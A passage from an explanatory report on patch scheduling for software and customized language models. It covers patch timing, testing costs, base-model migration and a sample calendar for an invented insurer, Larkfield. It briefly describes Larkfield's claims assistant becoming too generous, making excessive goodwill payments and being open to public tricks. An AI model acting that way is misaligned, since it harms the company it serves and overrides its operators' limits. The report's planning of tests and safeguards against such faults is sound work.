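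The best wait depends more on how common faults are than on how quickly they come to light. With *B* at 1,000*h* and a halving time of 17.5 days instead of 10, it is still about 17 days. If 18% of patches were also bad, as in the 2002 data, it would be 49 days, though many of the revisions in that data were probably too minor for *B* to be close to 1,000*h*.

The example also reveals a mistake in the original method. The total risk is lowest when one more day of waiting adds exactly as much risk from exposure as it removes from the patch. Beattie and colleagues instead place the minimum where the two curves cross, which is not correct in general. With *B* at 1,000*h* the difference hardly matters, because the curves cross at 16 days. With *B* at 200*h* they cross at about 6 days, and waiting that long makes the total risk 28% higher than patching immediately.

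In a footnote, Beattie and colleagues raise the further objection that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because somebody has to install a patch early for its faults to come to light.

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) reconstructed, from records, 350 real campaigns by 86 groups known for persistent, targeted attacks. They then calculated which campaigns would have succeeded under different ways of updating five common Windows programs. For a company that such groups target, waiting one month to install each update made the odds of a break-in 4.9 times as high as updating immediately, and waiting three months made them 9.1 times as high. Even with immediate updating, 14% to 33% of the campaigns would still have succeeded.

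They also found that a company that installed only the versions that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities would make 12% of the updates, and its odds of a break-in would not change significantly. A sequel, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), concludes that it is rational to rush to patch disclosed vulnerabilities and otherwise do nothing. That conclusion goes rather far, because 350 campaigns could be too few to reveal a difference between two strategies.

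### Why waiting helps less with a customized model

The 18-day answer depends on other people running the same patched software and reporting what goes wrong. But nobody else runs the combination of base model, adapter and instructions used in the claims assistant at Larkfield, the invented insurer. If no one else's experience is relevant, the 5% chance stays at 5% however long Larkfield waits, and each day of waiting adds *h* to the cost.

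Larkfield can lower the risk only by testing the patched model itself. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a mathematical model that fits this situation better, although it concerns the company that writes the patch. In that model, delaying the release increases losses from attacks but reduces losses from inadequate testing, and the best release date is the one with the lowest total loss.

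Suppose five days of testing catches four out of five bad patches, leaving a 1% chance that a bad one gets through. The figures below ignore staff time and the delay from remaking failed patches.

| Larkfield's choice | Cost if *B* = 1,000*h* | Cost if *B* = 200*h* |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once, untested | 50*h* | 10*h* |
| Wait 18 days, untested | 68*h* | 28*h* |
| Test for 5 days | 15*h* | 7*h* |
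| Test for 10 days, catching half of the remaining bad patches | 15*h* | 11*h* |

Even at the lower value of *B*, testing is worthwhile, although waiting for other users' reports is not. The second five days gain nothing in either case, so Larkfield should start testing on the day it has the patch and release it when the planned tests finish. A temporary filter reduces *h* in the meantime, which makes longer testing easier to justify.

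Other customers' experience can be useful. If a provider adds the same patch to hundreds of models and an early customer finds that it breaks tool calls, it will probably break Larkfield's too. The same applies to a developer's corrected base model. These reports can reveal faults in the shared patch or base model, but not in how either interacts with Larkfield's own adapter.

### Monthly, quarterly or only when needed

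Software publishers used to release each security patch when it was ready. According to *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, Microsoft was the first to announce a predictable cycle, Oracle and Adobe followed, and security experts disagreed about whether this was a good idea. Customers have largely adopted regular schedules too. In survey data that Di Tizio and colleagues used, 57.5% of organizations updated monthly, 24.9% weekly and 7.7% quarterly.

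If each patch independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of *n* patches is bad is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares three schedules. Its event-driven column assumes that five faults a year are serious enough to need a patch.

| | Monthly | Quarterly | Event-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches a year | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one bad patch | 46% | 19% | 23% |
| Average wait before work on a new fault begins | 15 days | 46 days | None |
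| Test rounds a year for 40 models | 480 | 160 | 200 |

The 5% chance that any one patch is bad is a stand-in from software. If it were 2%, the chance of at least one bad patch in a year would be 22% with monthly patching and 8% with quarterly patching. At 15%, it would be 86% and 48%. The calculation assumes that a quarterly patch is no riskier than a monthly one, although it may contain three months of repairs. If the risk came from each repair rather than each release, patching less often would not reduce it.

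Which schedule costs less depends on how well the company tests. If six faults a year appear at random times, and each costs *h* a day until the next patch, exposure costs about 91*h* a year with monthly patching and 274*h* with quarterly patching. With *B* at 1,000*h* and no testing, bad patches add 600*h* to the monthly schedule and 200*h* to the quarterly one, so quarterly patching is cheaper, at 474*h* against 691*h*. If tests catch four out of five bad patches, monthly patching is cheaper, at 211*h* against 314*h*. Good tests therefore favor frequent patches, until the work of testing becomes the main cost.

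Event-driven patching looks best in the table, but it works only if the company learns of faults in its model. Di Tizio and colleagues could test the strategy because a public database lists software vulnerabilities, and no equivalent exists for models. Nobody would have reported that the claims assistant had become too generous. The Java projects in Hasan and colleagues' study mostly picked up security fixes during routine updates, which suggests that teams without a routine tend not to start patching. A sensible compromise is to test every month, patch every quarter, and patch sooner if a test or an incident reveals a serious fault.

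### Testing forty models

A bank with 40 customized models has to repeat all this work for each one. Larkfield's acceptance plan uses 7,900 prompts per round, including the retest after further tuning. Forty models would need about 3.8 million answers a year on a monthly schedule, compared with 1.3 million on a quarterly one. Computers can generate and grade the answers, but people still have to read the flagged answers and the negative flips, and approve the release. If that takes two working days per round, the bank needs more than four full-time employees for a monthly schedule and one and a half for a quarterly one.

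At the 5% failure rate, one quarterly round on 40 models has an 87% chance of producing at least one bad patch, if the faults are independent. A shared patch would make them less independent, so the bank might have no failures in most quarters and a dozen in another. The bank should therefore patch two or three less important models first, then the others at a steady pace of about three models a week for quarterly patching or nine for monthly patching.

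The bank can patch some of the 40 more often than others. An assistant that can move customers' money might justify monthly patches, while a tool that summarizes internal meetings might need only one or two a year.

### When to move to a new base model

Arif and colleagues presented their learned prefix as a way to repair models between major versions, which they said typically arrive once or twice a year. The dates in Microsoft's June 2026 list show a faster pace.

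| Model | Version date | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |

A new version came out every 65 days on average. Arif and colleagues might not count all of these as major, but for a customer each one is a different base model that needs its own adapter. A quarterly patch for GPT-5.1 would have arrived after GPT-5.2 was available.

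Customers who fine-tune seem to have had fewer choices. The fine-tuned models section of Microsoft's list contains only the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and o4-mini, none newer than April 2025. The listed versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are about eight months apart, much closer to what Arif and colleagues assumed. A company planning when to change models should therefore follow only the release dates of models it can tune.

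Moving to every new version would be wasteful anyway. Suppose a move takes 30 working days, including retraining, full testing and a staged release. Moving every 18 months would take an average of 20 days' work a year, every 12 months would take 30, and every 65 days would take about 170. Moving every 12 months instead of 18 is worthwhile if the newer base saves more than 10 days of patching work a year, or reduces harm by an equivalent amount.

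Moving to a new base model is usually better than patching again when the old base will soon be retired. If making and testing a patch costs as much as 30 days of exposure, then patching a model with 25 days left costs more than the exposure it prevents, and a filter is the better choice. Moving also makes sense when no repair strength meets the company's limits, or when the developer keeps correcting faults in the new base that the customer would have to repair by hand in the old one.

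The company shouldn't rely on a claim that the successor is safer, because base models respond differently to the same fine-tuning, as Paramkusham found. Before deciding whether to switch, it should tune a trial adapter on the successor and compare the result with the patched old model. If the old base has several months left, patching a small, well-understood fault is usually cheaper than switching.

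### How AI changed software patching in 2026

Software companies had to rethink their schedules in 2026 because AI tools began to find flaws much faster. By 13 November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed that year, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, quotes figures showing that Microsoft's monthly release fixed 570 flaws in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, and he attributes the rise to AI. Hendrix and Faler give 622 for July, so the counts depend on the method. *Patching under AI pressure* (myITforum, 2026) counted about 1,093 fixes in Microsoft's November release, after an even larger release in October.

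Several publishers now patch more often. Oracle began monthly releases in May, according to クラウド Watch's *日本オラクル、フロンティアAI時代の新たなサイバー脅威に対応する新施策を発表* (2026), a Japanese trade report. It still issues large quarterly updates, and Kovacs (2026) reported in *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU* that October's contained 1,295 patches. The monthly releases are meant to be smaller, more urgent and easier to install, though Oracle announced 652 patches for November. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

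Official advice has changed too. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to prepare for a wave of patches by automating updates and starting with systems that face the internet, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In June, CISA (2026) ordered American federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, though some flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. The deadline depends on whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them.

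Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for the American government, told providers that their old process of monthly scanning was insufficient and that the new deadlines were maximums. Deadlines can be shorter in urgent cases. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order due two days later.

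The case that faster patching has broken more systems is weak so far. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within a week. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch, but the research chief at Downdetector, which collects outage reports, saw some coincidence and a falling trend. Hochstein (2026) listed nine incidents from that week in *Incidents in the news* and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching in only one, at the National Security Agency.

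The volume may not keep growing, either. Schneier expected further increases, while Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the volume had peaked, as Hendrix and Faler note.

None of these figures counts safety faults in language models, so they don't show that Larkfield needs to patch its assistant every two weeks. CISA's four questions are more useful because they are easy to adapt to a model. Larkfield can ask whether policyholders or only employees can reach the assistant, whether people are already using the trick, whether a script could repeat it thousands of times, and whether the assistant can only write text or can also approve payments.

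### A sample calendar

Suppose Larkfield's new base model will stop accepting training on 30 September next year and shut down on 30 November. The company could plan the year like this:

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| First week of every month | Add newly reported tricks to the test set, test the live assistant for harmful compliance and over-refusal, and check the provider's retirement dates |
| January | Review the test limits and rehearse a rollback |
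| February | Routine patch: one week to make it, one week to test it, then a staged release |
| May | Tune on the spring's conversations, run every test, patch the result and run every test again |
| June | Train trial adapters on two possible successors and choose one |
| August | Last routine patch for the old base |
| September | Train, patch and test the assistant on the new base |
| 30 September | Training on the old base ends |
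| October | Release the new assistant in stages, keeping the old one ready for rollback |
| 30 November | The old base shuts down |

Any extra round of tuning needs a full retest, whatever the month, because it may have undone the previous patch. The August patch should go ahead only if testing finds something worth fixing, since the assistant has just three months left.

Emergencies follow a separate set of deadlines, which Larkfield chose by adapting CISA's questions:

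| Fault | Within a day | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| People are using it and it can cause serious loss, such as revealing another policyholder's claim | Add a filter or switch off the tool involved | Tested patch within 14 days |
| The trick is public, but there is no sign of anyone using it on Larkfield | Check whether it works on the assistant | Tested patch within 30 days if it does |
| Only Larkfield's own tests have revealed it, and the harm is minor | Record it | Next routine patch |
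| The assistant has learned a bad habit, such as excessive goodwill payments | Cap the payments in software | Better examples in the next round of tuning |

An emergency patch goes through the same tests as a routine one. The filter allows time for the tests, most of which run automatically. With three routine and two emergency patches in a year, the chance of releasing at least one bad patch would be 23% without Larkfield's tests, and about 5% if the tests catch four out of five bad patches.

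The plan leaves two months between finishing the new assistant and losing the old one. If the new assistant fails its tests in September, the old one can keep answering policyholders while Larkfield tries again. But from 1 October, the company could repair the old assistant only with instructions and filters.
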